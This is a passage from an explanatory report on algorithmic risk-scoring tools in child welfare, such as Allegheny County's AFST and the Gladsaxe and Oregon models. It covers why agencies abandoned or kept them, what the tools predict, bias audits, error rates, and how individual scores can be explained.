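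In a test of Japan's AI tool for detecting child abuse, managers disagreed with its scores in about 60 percent of cases. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, described these cases as errors, although managers can be wrong too. But low scores worried the managers three times as often as high ones, and a score that was too low could leave a child in danger. The agency concluded that centers were unlikely to use the tool and that it might lead them into mistakes, so it postponed the release. As in New Zealand, the decision came before the bad publicity. The agency published the decision and its reasons in committee papers in December 2024, more than two months before a newspaper story made the project notorious.

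The London borough of Hackney gave a similar reason in 2019, when it dropped a pilot that combined council and other records to identify families who might need early help. The council said the system had not delivered the expected benefits.

Another Japanese tool stayed in use despite much worse publicity. Mie Prefecture has used software to support custody decisions since 2020. In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died there, and reporters learned that the software had given her case a "protection rate" of 39 percent, meaning that staff had taken children into custody in 39 percent of similar past cases. Staff had decided against custody in February 2022 and obtained the figure the next day, but many stories implied that they had left her at home because of it. A review committee found that staff had barely used the software to make the decision, and the prefecture responded by telling them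 to check the software's results more consistently.

### A Danish project that nobody could defend

Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen, wanted to find struggling families before their children showed symptoms. *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed") (Kristensen, 2022) reconstructs the project from its documents and 13 interviews with politicians, managers and staff. The municipality planned to combine 44 possible warning signs about children up to six, using different departments' records. A caseworker would review each result and either delete it or ask the family's permission to open a case. If the family refused, the caseworker would delete the file.

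The developers of Gladsaxe's model chose a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, because people can follow each step. By that standard, the planned model was one of the more explainable in the field. But in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder report that one of Gladsaxe's leaders also told them residents' data would sit in a "black box" that no employee could open, which the leader meant as a privacy protection. A mother might be glad that employees can't browse her records, but she would still have to trust the model's results.

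The council approved the application for legal exemptions by 24 votes to 1 in September 2017. In early 2018 the national government cited the project in its plan against "ghettos," and critics began comparing it to Orwell's *1984*. News stories described a points system, and the Eticas Foundation still lists the supposed values, including 3,000 points for mental illness and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. Kristensen found that the municipality had planned no such system, only percentages for groups of children. His interviewees were insiders with reason to blame the press, but he also had the internal documents. The managers conceded that they had published no clear account of their own, which made it easy for the inaccurate one to spread.

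Staff kept working on the model for months after the uproar, although the data were hard to obtain and of uncertain quality, and a new data protection law did not give them the permission they needed. In December 2018, thieves stole four computers from the town hall, one of which held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 national identity numbers. The theft was not directly connected to the model, but it damaged trust in the municipality. A party in the national government withdrew its support, and managers shelved the project in January 2019.

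Councillors told Kristensen that they had approved the aim without fully understanding the method, and several felt unprepared to join the debate when the criticism came. A technical report that satisfies a data scientist would not have helped them at a public meeting, and anyone asking councillors to approve a model might keep this in mind.

Ratner and Schrøder examined all four Danish attempts to build such models between 2017 and 2022 and found that none reached full use. One was the research project that had planned to show families a sheet of inputs. The legal problems that stopped its trial were disputed. A government lawyer twice approved the trial, while a legal scholar questioned the basis for it. *Failing Our Youngest*, a later audit of the tool, reported inconsistent scores and age discrimination. The auditors got only partial access, and needed a freedom of information request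 to get it, so the project team was less open with outside experts than it had planned to be with parents.

### The same worry about bias, with different results

The Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* brought the AFST to national attention in April 2022. Its reporters had obtained an analysis of county data by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. From August 2016 to May 2018, the tool's scores marked 32.5 percent of Black children reported for neglect for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of white children. Screeners often disagreed with the scores, and the researchers found that the screeners' decisions reduced the gap.

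The county confirmed that for more than two years a technical fault sometimes showed screeners scores that were too high or too low. Robin Frank, who represents parents in Pittsburgh, recalled a judge demanding to know one family's score. The county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case.

Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department and helped pioneer the tool, called the racial comparison "hypothetical" because staff could always override a score. The county also objected that the data were old. The researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions, but the county kept the tool.

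Three weeks after the article appeared, Oregon's Department of Human Services told its staff that hotline workers would stop using a similar model at the end of June. In an email, the department said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department about racial bias after reading the article, so the coverage may well have hastened the decision. But a spokesman said that officials had long been considering a new screening process, and that the model could not work with the checklist they had chosen, Structured Decision Making. He would not say what disparities had influenced them.

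That silence is odd because Oregon had published more about its model than most agencies do. In a November 2019 report, Oregon DHS listed more than 180 variables, all from the state's own child welfare records. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 4 for the chance of removal if staff investigated, and another for the chance of a future investigation if they did not. In a test on past reports covering 144,166 children, 55 percent of those who scored 4 for removal were later removed, compared with 1 percent of those who scored 1.

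The report also gives the removal model's accuracy as 79 percent, which could easily mislead a councillor. Only 7 percent of the children were removed, so a model that predicted "no removal" for every child would have been right 93 percent of the time but useless. Only about one in five children who scored 3 or 4, meaning above-average risk, was later removed.

Oregon had also tried to correct for bias by setting different thresholds for different racial and ethnic groups. This was meant to make the rates of two errors more equal across groups: high scores for children who were not later removed (false alarms) and low scores for children who were. On the state's own measure, where 1 means identical error rates, balance improved from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell by two points. The rate of false alarms fell from 34 to 27 percent for the group coded "NV" in the report, apparently Native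 American children, but rose from 15 to 21 percent for Black children. The overall measure doesn't show this increase, so only readers of the detailed results could ask whether Black families should face more false alarms.

California's state government stopped earlier, for similar reasons. Its Department of Social Services had spent $195,273 on a two-year grant to develop a concept with a team led by Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the state had looked into the effects on racial equity and that "these findings resulted in the state ceasing exploration." He did not describe the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they concerned this model or would apply to any model built on the same records.

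Los Angeles County kept using a model despite a worrying early figure from its pilot in the city of Lancaster. Black children were the subjects of nearly half of the investigations that the tool flagged for extra scrutiny, though they made up 22 percent of the city's children. The tool selected from investigations that were already open, so its effect on the disparity depends on how many of those involved Black children. It added nothing if their share was already nearly half, but a great deal if their share was a quarter. The county did not immediately explain the figure. It said it would decide later in 2022 whether to expand the pilot, and lists of adopters from 2026 show that it still uses a model to supervise investigations.

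### Which explanation fits best

Secrecy is a poor explanation for which agencies dropped their models. Oregon dropped its model even though it had published the variables, and New York still uses a model whose variables it does not disclose. Illinois is the only clear case of an agency cancelling a model whose method was secret, and even there the director complained about the predictions. Secrecy may still have made models harder to defend. When reporters started asking about Rapid Safety Feedback, no independent expert could vouch for it, and the councillors in Gladsaxe could not explain a project they had voted for.

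Poor accuracy best explains the withdrawals in Japan and Hackney, and probably in Illinois. It had little to do with the decisions in New Zealand, where the minister objected to the test itself, or in Oregon and California, where officials talked about race. Allegheny's model also produced faulty scores, but the county fixed them and kept using it. Fear of bias does not fully explain the withdrawals either, because Allegheny and Los Angeles were accused of bias, as Oregon was, and kept their models. Bad publicity did real damage in Gladsaxe and may have hastened Oregon's withdrawal, but Allegheny has kept the AFST, which has probably had more bad publicity than any other child welfare model.

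The outcomes correspond somewhat better to whether the person in charge had a stake in the model. Tolley and Walker had each inherited a predecessor's project, and Dalton was defending her own. But Los Angeles kept its tool even though it was looking for a new director during the pilot, and Gladsaxe's managers believed in their project until it ended. The reasoning may also be circular, since it is easy to conclude after the fact that a surviving model must have had a committed defender.

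There are so few cases that almost any of these explanations fits if one allows an exception or two. The cases are also not independent. Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan worked on models for both New Zealand and Allegheny, and Oregon copied much of Allegheny's approach. The stated reasons come from officials who had to justify themselves, and concern about equity is easier to announce than wasted money. These are also the cases that made the news. The ACLU counted at least 26 states that had considered algorithmic tools and 11 or more that had used them, so a dozen or more states may have quietly decided against one. Their reasons would test these explanations better than another account of Gladsaxe would.

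Kishimoto and Kudo propose that agencies set the conditions for stopping a project before it begins, and record the reasons and lessons if it fails. They argue that Japanese officials otherwise tend to let weak programs continue, because canceling one can damage a career. For a screening model, the conditions might include a maximum rate of false alarms for each racial group and a deadline for completing an outside test. If Oregon had written down such limits in 2018, the public could have checked in 2022 which one the model had broken.

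## Choosing what to predict and which records to use

A limit on false alarms is useful only if people know what counts as one. In Allegheny County, the target, meaning the event that developers train the model to predict, is a child's removal by a court within two years. A high score therefore counts as a false alarm if no court removes the child in that time, even if someone beat the child throughout. If a court removes a child who was safe, the high score counts as correct.

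Documentation should start with the target and the records, because the rest of it can't be interpreted without them. An accuracy figure measures how well a model predicts its target, and a case explanation can list only the recorded facts that raised or lowered the estimate. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has been inconsistent about what its AFST score predicts. It first described the score as predicting both removal and "future involvement in child welfare," and later used the word "harm" on its web page. These are three different claims about the same score, since many families have further contact with the agency without losing a child.

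### Why the AFST predicts removal

No agency has a complete record of which children suffer abuse or neglect, but a removal leaves a dated court order. Removal therefore serves as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe directly. According to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), the AFST's developers chose removal because they considered it a good proxy for severe maltreatment and because call screeners do not decide it. If screeners decided the outcome, they might follow the scores and make the predictions come true.

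That second reason is only partly convincing. Screeners don't remove children, but removals usually come after an investigation, and the AFST influences which families the county investigates. Keeping the score from investigators reduces its effect on the outcome it predicts but doesn't eliminate it.

Removal also depends on what caseworkers and judges decide. Suppose two mothers leave their children alone at night. One has a sister who takes the children in. The other has nobody, so her caseworker gets a court order to remove them. The children were in the same danger, but the model's training data will include only one removal. If caseworkers were quicker to seek removal from poor or Black families in the years the data cover, the model will tend to score similar families higher. Those scores will then appear accurate when tested against removals from the same years.

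In their 2019 methodology report for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the developers call it a valid concern that the AFST may predict "institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying danger. Chouldechova and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate this kind of problem from ordinary inaccuracy. They propose an oracle that predicts with certainty which children a court will remove. A screener using it still wouldn't know whether the removal was justified, or whether some help for the family could prevent it.

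Another limit, which a reader of the documentation could easily miss, is that the score estimates the chance of removal assuming the county investigates. Developers can observe removals reliably only among families that the county investigated, so they trained the model on 46,503 of their 76,964 records. Screeners use the score for every general protective services call, including the kinds of calls that earlier screeners dismissed. Early checks on dismissed families who were soon reported again and then investigated suggested that the model still worked for them, but the developers wrote that they needed to do considerably more testing.

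### Checking removal against hospital records

One way to test a proxy is to compare the scores with something the agency doesn't control. The developers linked the second version of the AFST to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use, and compared children whose reports met the high-risk rule with the other children. In the table, 1 means no difference, and 1.46 means that the odds of a hospital visit were 46 percent higher for the high-risk group.

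| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Children the model labeled high-risk had more injuries, so the model evidently predicts something besides the agency's habits. The relationship is modest, though, and a high-risk label was less informative about the chance of injury for Black children than for other children.

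The developers included cancer as a check because abuse does not cause it, so a good measure of abuse risk should be unrelated to it. They concluded that the AFST was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only," but their figures don't support the word "only." Among children who were not Black, the high-risk label was associated with cancer visits about as strongly as with abusive injuries, and the association with cancer was statistically significant. Childhood cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but the label may partly reflect poor health or heavier use of that hospital.

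The developers also looked at deaths and near-deaths. Each additional point on the score was associated with about 7 more of these events per 100,000 records, but they are so rare that even a score of 20 is a poor guide to whether a particular child will die.

*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, provides better evidence. The researchers used state hospital records that the tool's developers had not had, and they examined the control group, where access to the tool could not have affected outcomes. Children with higher scores had more hospital stays of the kinds that maltreatment can cause, and this pattern held across racial and socioeconomic groups. Such scores can therefore be informative about harm, but each agency still has to show that its own score is, because the Allegheny results were less consistent.

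### Why the AFST stopped predicting repeat reports

The first version of the AFST, in use until November 2018, used two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if it didn't. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. The developers give the example of an older child who scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, and a younger one who scored 7 and 11. The screener saw 15 and could not tell that it was the score for a repeat report.

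Repeat reports are easy to record but are a poor sign of danger. Parents fighting over custody may report each other many times, and a hostile neighbor may keep reporting the same family. The developers also found that racial disproportion was greatest at the reporting stage, so predicting reports tended to overrepresent Black children. In a comparison with hospital records, the repeat-report score added no information about injuries beyond what the removal score provided. Screeners didn't find that its high scores matched the calls they thought needed investigating, and county leaders never really supported it.

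At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania also widened the group of people legally required to report suspected abuse, and reports increased. The developers had trained the model on records from before the change, so it would have been unreliable even if repeat reports had been a sensible target.

The second version predicted removal alone. In explaining the change, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) wrote that the repeat-report model "lacked face validity," meaning that it did not appear to measure what it was supposed to. That criticism is fair, but the model had contributed to live screening decisions for more than two years. An ethics review, community meetings and a technical report had not prevented its use. Asking what innocent reasons a family could have for a high score might have done so.

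### New York's choice of abuse findings

ACS chose a narrower target, a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The city's term for this, "severe harm," doesn't quite fit. The target may include a physical abuse case that concerns a bruise, and it would probably exclude a child who nearly starves, because that is usually neglect.

Leaving out neglect helps because investigators are most likely to confuse poverty with danger in neglect cases. An injury is firmer evidence than an untidy kitchen, but investigators still have to decide who caused it, and The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) notes that Black families can face more scrutiny over injuries than white families in similar circumstances.

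The outcome that the AFST predicts requires a judge's order, while ACS itself decides whether to substantiate an allegation. The AFST's developers gave substantiation as an example of a target they wanted to avoid, because workers might substantiate cases on the basis of a model's scores. ACS reduces this risk by withholding scores from investigators. However, its reviewers can direct investigators to interview more people in the highest-ranked cases, and those interviews may uncover abuse that would have gone unnoticed in another family. If ACS later trains the model on those findings, the model's earlier rankings will have partly shaped its training data.

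An internal ACS audit obtained by The Markup warned that "poor or biased proxies" could harm families and perpetuate bias. It found that the training data, from cases in 2013 and 2014, probably contained some bias, but that the model predicted harm in past cases better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as a child under one or a caretaker who abused drugs. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman replied that no predictive tool is entirely free of bias, and that the agency checks whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal bias in the agency's own findings if it uses those findings as the correct answers.

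A model's measured accuracy depends on the period it predicts over as well as the event it predicts. In a 2021 disclosure, New York City gave the ACS model's target as abuse substantiated within 18 months, but later disclosures give 24 months. More investigations will lead to a finding in 24 months than in 18, so a larger share of the cases the model flags will have one, even if the model has not improved. Accuracy figures from different years are therefore comparable only if the target stayed the same.

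### Which records the AFST uses

Allegheny had an unusually wide range of records to choose from. In 2017, its Data Warehouse covered 29 areas of human services and held more than 640 million records on about a million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). The first two versions of the AFST used the warehouse differently.

| Type of record | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
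| Earlier child welfare contact | Yes | Yes |
| Allegations in the current report | No | Yes |
| County jail | Yes | Yes |
| Juvenile probation | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioral health | Yes, including diagnoses | Only whether and how recently a person used services |
| Birth | No | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | No |

"Behavioral health" here means mental health care and treatment for addiction. By 2023, the county was using a third version, which again included diagnoses as well as jail and juvenile probation records.

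The developers dropped benefit records because the data had changed and no longer matched the records used to build the model, not as a concession to critics who said that the model penalized families for being poor. They dropped most of the behavioral health details for much the same reason and planned to restore them. Version 2 kept other signs of poverty. Its 126 variables included the local poverty rate, whether the mother had finished high school, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

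The county's published list of variables for version 2 does not include race, but *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, a short account by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), lists race as one of the factors behind the score. Several of the variables are closely related to race, but a lawyer who claimed that version 2 used race itself would lose that argument.

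Families who use public services have more records that a model can use. Suppose two mothers in Pittsburgh have depression. One goes to a clinic through a county program, and the other pays a private psychiatrist. Normally, only the first will have a behavioral health record in the county's data warehouse. The second will look like she never needed help, just as a father who was jailed in another county will look like he was never in jail. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that agencies keep more data on some families "simply by dint of being poor and on welfare."

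There is still a good argument for using the records. When the county reviewed cases that had ended in a critical incident, it found many in which screeners had dismissed several calls. Each dismissal was defensible on its own, but the full history suggested that the child needed help. Screeners could already open the same files, but a screener might base one decision on a father's recent arrest and ignore a similar arrest in the next case. Removing a type of record from the model does not stop screeners from reading it, so an agency that thinks the record is unfair should consider how both the model and the screeners use it.

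### The 2023 audit of the AFST

*The Devil is in the Details*, the audit by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is the fullest outside examination of these choices. The county gave the auditors anonymized records from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights for several versions of the model, and three months of actual scores from early 2021. The auditors mainly studied a slightly updated version 2, which was in use in July 2021. They recalculated scores under different rules and retrained the model without certain records.

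The auditors tested how behavioral health records affected scores by comparing people whose recorded facts differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioral health history. Scores were zero to three points higher for those with the history. Three points would raise a child's score from 15, which sets no default, to 18, which in most families sets the default to investigation, so a parent could reach that threshold because someone in the report had once sought treatment. The Justice Department has also scrutinized the tool over possible civil rights violations.

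The auditors then asked what the county gained from such records. They used the area under the curve, or AUC, which is how often a model gives a higher score to a child who was later removed than to one who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Danish team also used this measure to compare its methods. The county's full model had an AUC of 0.739. Dropping juvenile probation records lowered it to 0.737, as did separately dropping the variables that record whether a person was *ever* in jail, on juvenile probation or in a benefit program, which a family can never change. Dropping all of these and the behavioral health records together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

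These records were common, and more so among Black families. In 65 percent of reported Black households, someone had been in the county jail at some point, compared with 40 percent of other households. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27 and 9 percent.

The auditors also examined the effect of giving a whole household one score. They imagined a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18. Only the youngest is an alleged victim, but the oldest child's score puts the family under the high-risk protocol. Under this rule, the tool would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Results for Black and other children were much more similar when each child was scored separately, and differences in the number of children per household did not explain the gap.

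The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The closest thing to a reply is the county's April 2024 research summary, in which it defends the AFST by its results, especially a smaller racial gap in screening decisions. That evidence matters, but a tool can narrow the overall gap and still add points when someone has sought treatment. The county has a better defense of the household score because, as the auditors note, staff had to assess every child in a report long before the AFST existed.

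In 2018, the developers argued that a model limited to proven causes of harm would be less accurate. Removing the records that the auditors tested reduced accuracy very little. But the audit does not show that removing them would do much to narrow the racial gap in recommended investigations. Among households with five or more people in the report, the gap fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points without the "ever" variables, probably because other records contain much of the same information. The case for leaving the records out is that they burden particular families for almost no gain in accuracy, and it would be reasonable to ask the county to explain in writing why it keeps them.

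### How often a warning is wrong

A councillor can learn very little from an AUC about how many families a model will wrongly flag. A reported AUC can also be wrong. The developers first reported an AUC of about 77 to 78 percent for the AFST, then found that they had let siblings from the same report fall into both the training and test data. They had also used the test records when choosing variables. With both mistakes corrected, a close copy of the model had an AUC of 74 percent.

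Overall accuracy, such as Oregon's figure of 79 percent, can mislead even more. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict from standard risk assessments whether children would return to their parents. It was right 86.4 percent of the time, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child did not go home. The study used assessments for only 145 families, but high overall accuracy can hide the same problem wherever most cases end the same way.

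The reason is the base rate, the share of all scored cases in which the predicted event occurs. New York City's *LL35* (2024), an annual disclosure of the city's algorithmic tools, reports that ACS has about 50,000 investigations a year and can review about 3,000. All the other figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 of the investigations will be followed by severe harm, and the model flags 400 of them.

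| | Severe harm follows | No severe harm follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 46,400 | 47,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

Of the 3,000 flags, 2,600 (87 percent) are wrong. The model is still useful, because its other 400 flags are correct, while choosing 3,000 cases at random would catch only about 60 of the 1,000. An agency could truthfully call this model 94 percent accurate, although flagging nobody would be 98 percent accurate. It could also truthfully report that the model wrongly flags only 5 percent of the families in which no severe harm follows.

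Even with a perfect model, most of these flags would be incorrect, because there are 3,000 places to fill and only 1,000 cases of severe harm. The other 2,000 places would go to families in which no severe harm follows. ACS's audit of its real model similarly found that the predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct," according to The Markup.

Removal is much more common among investigated families than severe harm is, so the AFST does better by this measure. The developers' test results for version 2 imply that, of every 1,000 investigated reports, the high-risk rule would have flagged 238. Courts later removed a child in 113 of those and did not in the other 125. The rule would have missed another 98 reports that ended in removal. (These figures follow the table in the methodology report, where 47.6 percent of flags were correct. The text beside it says 43 percent, and an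 auditor should ask which is right.)

Documentation should give error counts in this form, for the threshold and household rule that staff actually use. It should repeat the counts for each racial group and, where the data allow, for poor and better-off families. It should also give the base rate and the dates of the test cases, and explain how the developers kept test families out of the training data. Since a "wrong" flag means only that the target did not occur, the agency should also compare the flags with an outside measure such as hospital injuries. The documentation should state what happens to a family after a wrong flag, because 2,600 unnecessary home visits would be a very different mistake from 2,600 extra file reviews.

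## Explaining how one family's score was reached

Error counts measure how a model performs across thousands of families, but a mother or her lawyer will usually ask about one score. How well an agency can explain that score depends partly on the model. Some models add up weights, and a person could check the sum with a calculator. Others put each case through thousands of small tests.

### Adding up the weights

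Logistic regression, the method behind the first AFST, starts from a fixed number and adds or subtracts a weight for each recorded fact. Suppose someone calls the Pittsburgh hotline about a baby. With invented weights, the calculation might go like this:

| Recorded fact | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Earlier reports about the family | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Parent has a behavioral health record | +0.5 | −1.1 |
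| Child is under one | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| No jail record | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The model then converts the total, z, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718

A total of −0.9 gives a probability of 29 percent. Without the behavioral health record, the total would be −1.4 and the probability 20 percent, so the record adds nine percentage points to this family's estimate.

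How many percentage points the record adds depends on the family's other facts. If none of the other facts applied, the record would raise the total from −2.5 to −2.0 and the probability from 8 to 12 percent. For every family, though, it multiplies the odds of removal (the chance of removal divided by the chance of no removal) by about 1.65. An agency can therefore tell this mother that the record added nine percentage points, but it shouldn't print that figure in a leaflet for all families.

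### Turning a probability into a score

AFST scores are ranks. The developers sorted their records, one for each child in each report, by predicted probability and cut the list into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means the child's probability is among the highest 5 percent. The cutoffs below are invented, like the weights.

| Score | Lowest probability for that score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 19% |
| 17 | 22% |
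| 18 | 26% |
| 19 | 32% |
| 20 | 42% |

Under these cutoffs, the baby would score 18 with the behavioral health record and 16 without it, so the record alone would make investigation the default under the April 2024 rules. A lawyer who had the weights but not the cutoffs could calculate the 29 percent but would not know whether the record changed the default.

The steps between scores do not represent equal changes in the predicted probability of removal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two children who both score 19 may differ more in that probability than two who score 6 and 10. In the test data for version 2, only about 55 percent of reports with a child who scored 20 led to a removal within two years.

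Version 2 labels a report high-risk if even one child in it scores 18 to 20. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services therefore expected it to label 24 percent of reports high-risk, although scores that high cover 15 percent of the children's records. A case explanation has to identify the high-scoring child, or the mother may look for the reason in the wrong child's records.

### What a reader can trace in each kind of model

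The removal model in version 1 of the AFST was a logistic regression with 71 variables. For version 2, the developers used the LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the variables' weights. If a variable improves the fit to past cases by less than it adds to the penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero, which removes it from the model. The developers started with 451 variables, and the LASSO kept 126.

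Scoring a child with version 2 works like the invented sum, but with 126 possible lines. Anyone who had the weights, the cutoffs and the family's records could redo the calculation. The county published the list of variables and offers the weights on request.

The method used in the current version of the AFST is less certain. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) still calls the screening score a LASSO. The county's current web page gives neither a method nor a version, so anyone documenting the tool now should ask for both.

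The main alternative is a tree ensemble, which combines hundreds of decision trees. A single tree, like the one planned in Gladsaxe, is a series of questions, such as whether anyone reported the family in the past year and, if so, whether the child is under one. The last answer leads to a probability. A random forest grows each tree from a different random sample of cases and averages the results. XGBoost, another popular method, builds the trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting some of the earlier ones' errors.

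Decision trees are good at finding factors whose effects depend on each other. An earlier report might matter much more for a baby than for a teenager, for example, and a regression will miss this unless someone creates a variable for that combination. But the XGBoost model that the developers tested for version 2 had 1,000 trees with up to 14 questions on each path, so a single score could depend on up to 14,000 answers. An auditor could rerun the software and confirm the score, but no one could tell from those answers why the family received it.

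### Whether a readable model is less accurate

The AFST's developers compared these methods twice. The table gives each method's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | 2018 comparison | 2019 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of version 1 (regression, 71 variables) | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Plain logistic regression, all variables | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LASSO | Not tested | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.76 |
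| XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The opaque models seem to do better in the 2018 results from Chouldechova and colleagues. When each model flagged roughly the riskiest quarter of the records, XGBoost identified 61 percent of later removals and the copy of version 1 identified 54 percent, with about the same rate of false alarms. If those removals were justified, choosing the model that people can read would mean missing seven more of every hundred endangered children, which is a large loss.

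However, the copy of version 1 used 71 variables, while the tree ensembles could use about 800. The plain regression that used all of them did badly, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the old cases. The LASSO's penalty is meant to prevent this, and when the developers included the LASSO in 2019, it did as well as the tree ensembles. The two comparisons used different variables and test cases, so they don't show that XGBoost got worse. Under the high-risk rule, XGBoost still caught slightly more removals than the LASSO (57.4 percent against 53.7 percent), but it also flagged more reports.

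The county's documents are confusing on this point. In its FAQ, the department gives version 1 a corrected AUC of 70 percent and cites the 2018 paper. But in that paper, 0.70 is the AUC for the regression with all variables, not for the copy of version 1.

The models used to score families can be explained, but developers seem to have chosen them for practical reasons rather than to make explanation possible. The county's developers noted that simple weights were easier to implement and that complex trees were hard to debug. *Better Together* reports that the developers in the Colorado trial also considered random forests and XGBoost, but chose the LASSO because of its running time.

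Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks agencies should choose interpretable models on principle. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that trying to explain an opaque model instead of building an interpretable one is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do great harm.

One reason to agree with her is that a simple account of a complicated model can be badly wrong. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022) describes an attempt to explain an XGBoost model of reoffending by training a LASSO to imitate it. The LASSO accounted for only 38 percent of the variation in the XGBoost model's predictions, so it would have given a defendant a poor explanation of their score.

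One good reply to Rudin is that opaque models sometimes predict better, and when they do, choosing a readable model harms the people it misses. XGBoost was noticeably more accurate than the LASSO in the reoffending study. It also outperformed a readable score at predicting hospital patients' falls in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), although it was more sensitive to how the researchers defined high risk.

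Another reply is that an opaque model can be explained without imitating it. Some methods divide up the model's own output, and for tree ensembles they can do so exactly.

The third is that a readable formula may still give poor reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues write that even with a simple model, one can answer "why" only in a limited sense, because the model shows which values produced a high prediction but not what caused the danger. Someone could check every line of version 2's sum and still not understand why the number of perpetrators over 65 should matter.

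For child welfare records, the 2019 comparison favors Rudin's side of the argument about accuracy. An agency that wants to use a tree ensemble should have to show that the ensemble predicts more accurately than a LASSO on the agency's own data, with the same variables available to both. The third reply is more troubling because it applies to readable models too.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

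The weights alone don't show what sets a family apart. Earlier reports add 0.9 in the invented case, but if nearly every family that reaches the hotline has earlier reports, they can't explain why this one scored higher than most. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its players, deal with this by measuring each fact against an average. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula in a form close to this:

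φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and Σ means adding up the results for every such group. f(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the right-hand bracket is the change in that expected output when i is also known. The exclamation marks are factorials (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which those in S, and no others, come before i.

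Each fact's contribution is the average change it makes to the result when the facts about a family are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. For example, a tree model might add ten percentage points only when a family has both a baby and an earlier report. When such a family is compared with one that has neither, whichever fact is revealed first changes nothing and the second adds ten points, so each contributes five on average. The contributions always add up to the gap between the family's result and the average.

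For a linear model whose inputs are independent of one another, the formula becomes much simpler, because a fact makes the same change whenever it is revealed:

φᵢ = weight of i × (this family's value of i − average value of i)

If 40 percent of reported families have a behavioral health record, the record contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 to this family's total. A family without one gets 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2. Both figures apply to the total before the model converts it into a probability. If the agency instead compared this family with a group in which 80 percent have such a record, the contribution would drop to 0.1, so a case explanation should name the comparison group.

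The mother could be told that the record contributed 0.3 to her score or that deleting it would lower her score by 0.5, and both would be true. The 0.3 is based on a comparison with other families. If the record belongs to someone else, she needs the 0.5 figure.

### How a case explanation can mislead

Version 2 of the AFST includes both the number and the percentage of months a parent spent in the county jail during the past year, which are nearly the same fact. If jail adds 0.6 to a family's total, the whole 0.6 could come from one variable, or 0.3 could come from each, and the score would be the same. But if it were split, the explanation would show two smaller factors instead of one large one, and a list of the top few factors might leave jail out altogether. Adding up the contributions of related variables before showing them largely solves this.

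Overlap between different kinds of records is harder to handle. The Shapley formula requires the model's expected output when some facts are unknown, and programs estimate it in different ways. Suppose half of all families have both a jail record and a behavioral health record, and the other half have neither. If the model adds 1 to the score for a jail record and nothing for a behavioral health record, a family with both scores 0.5 above average.

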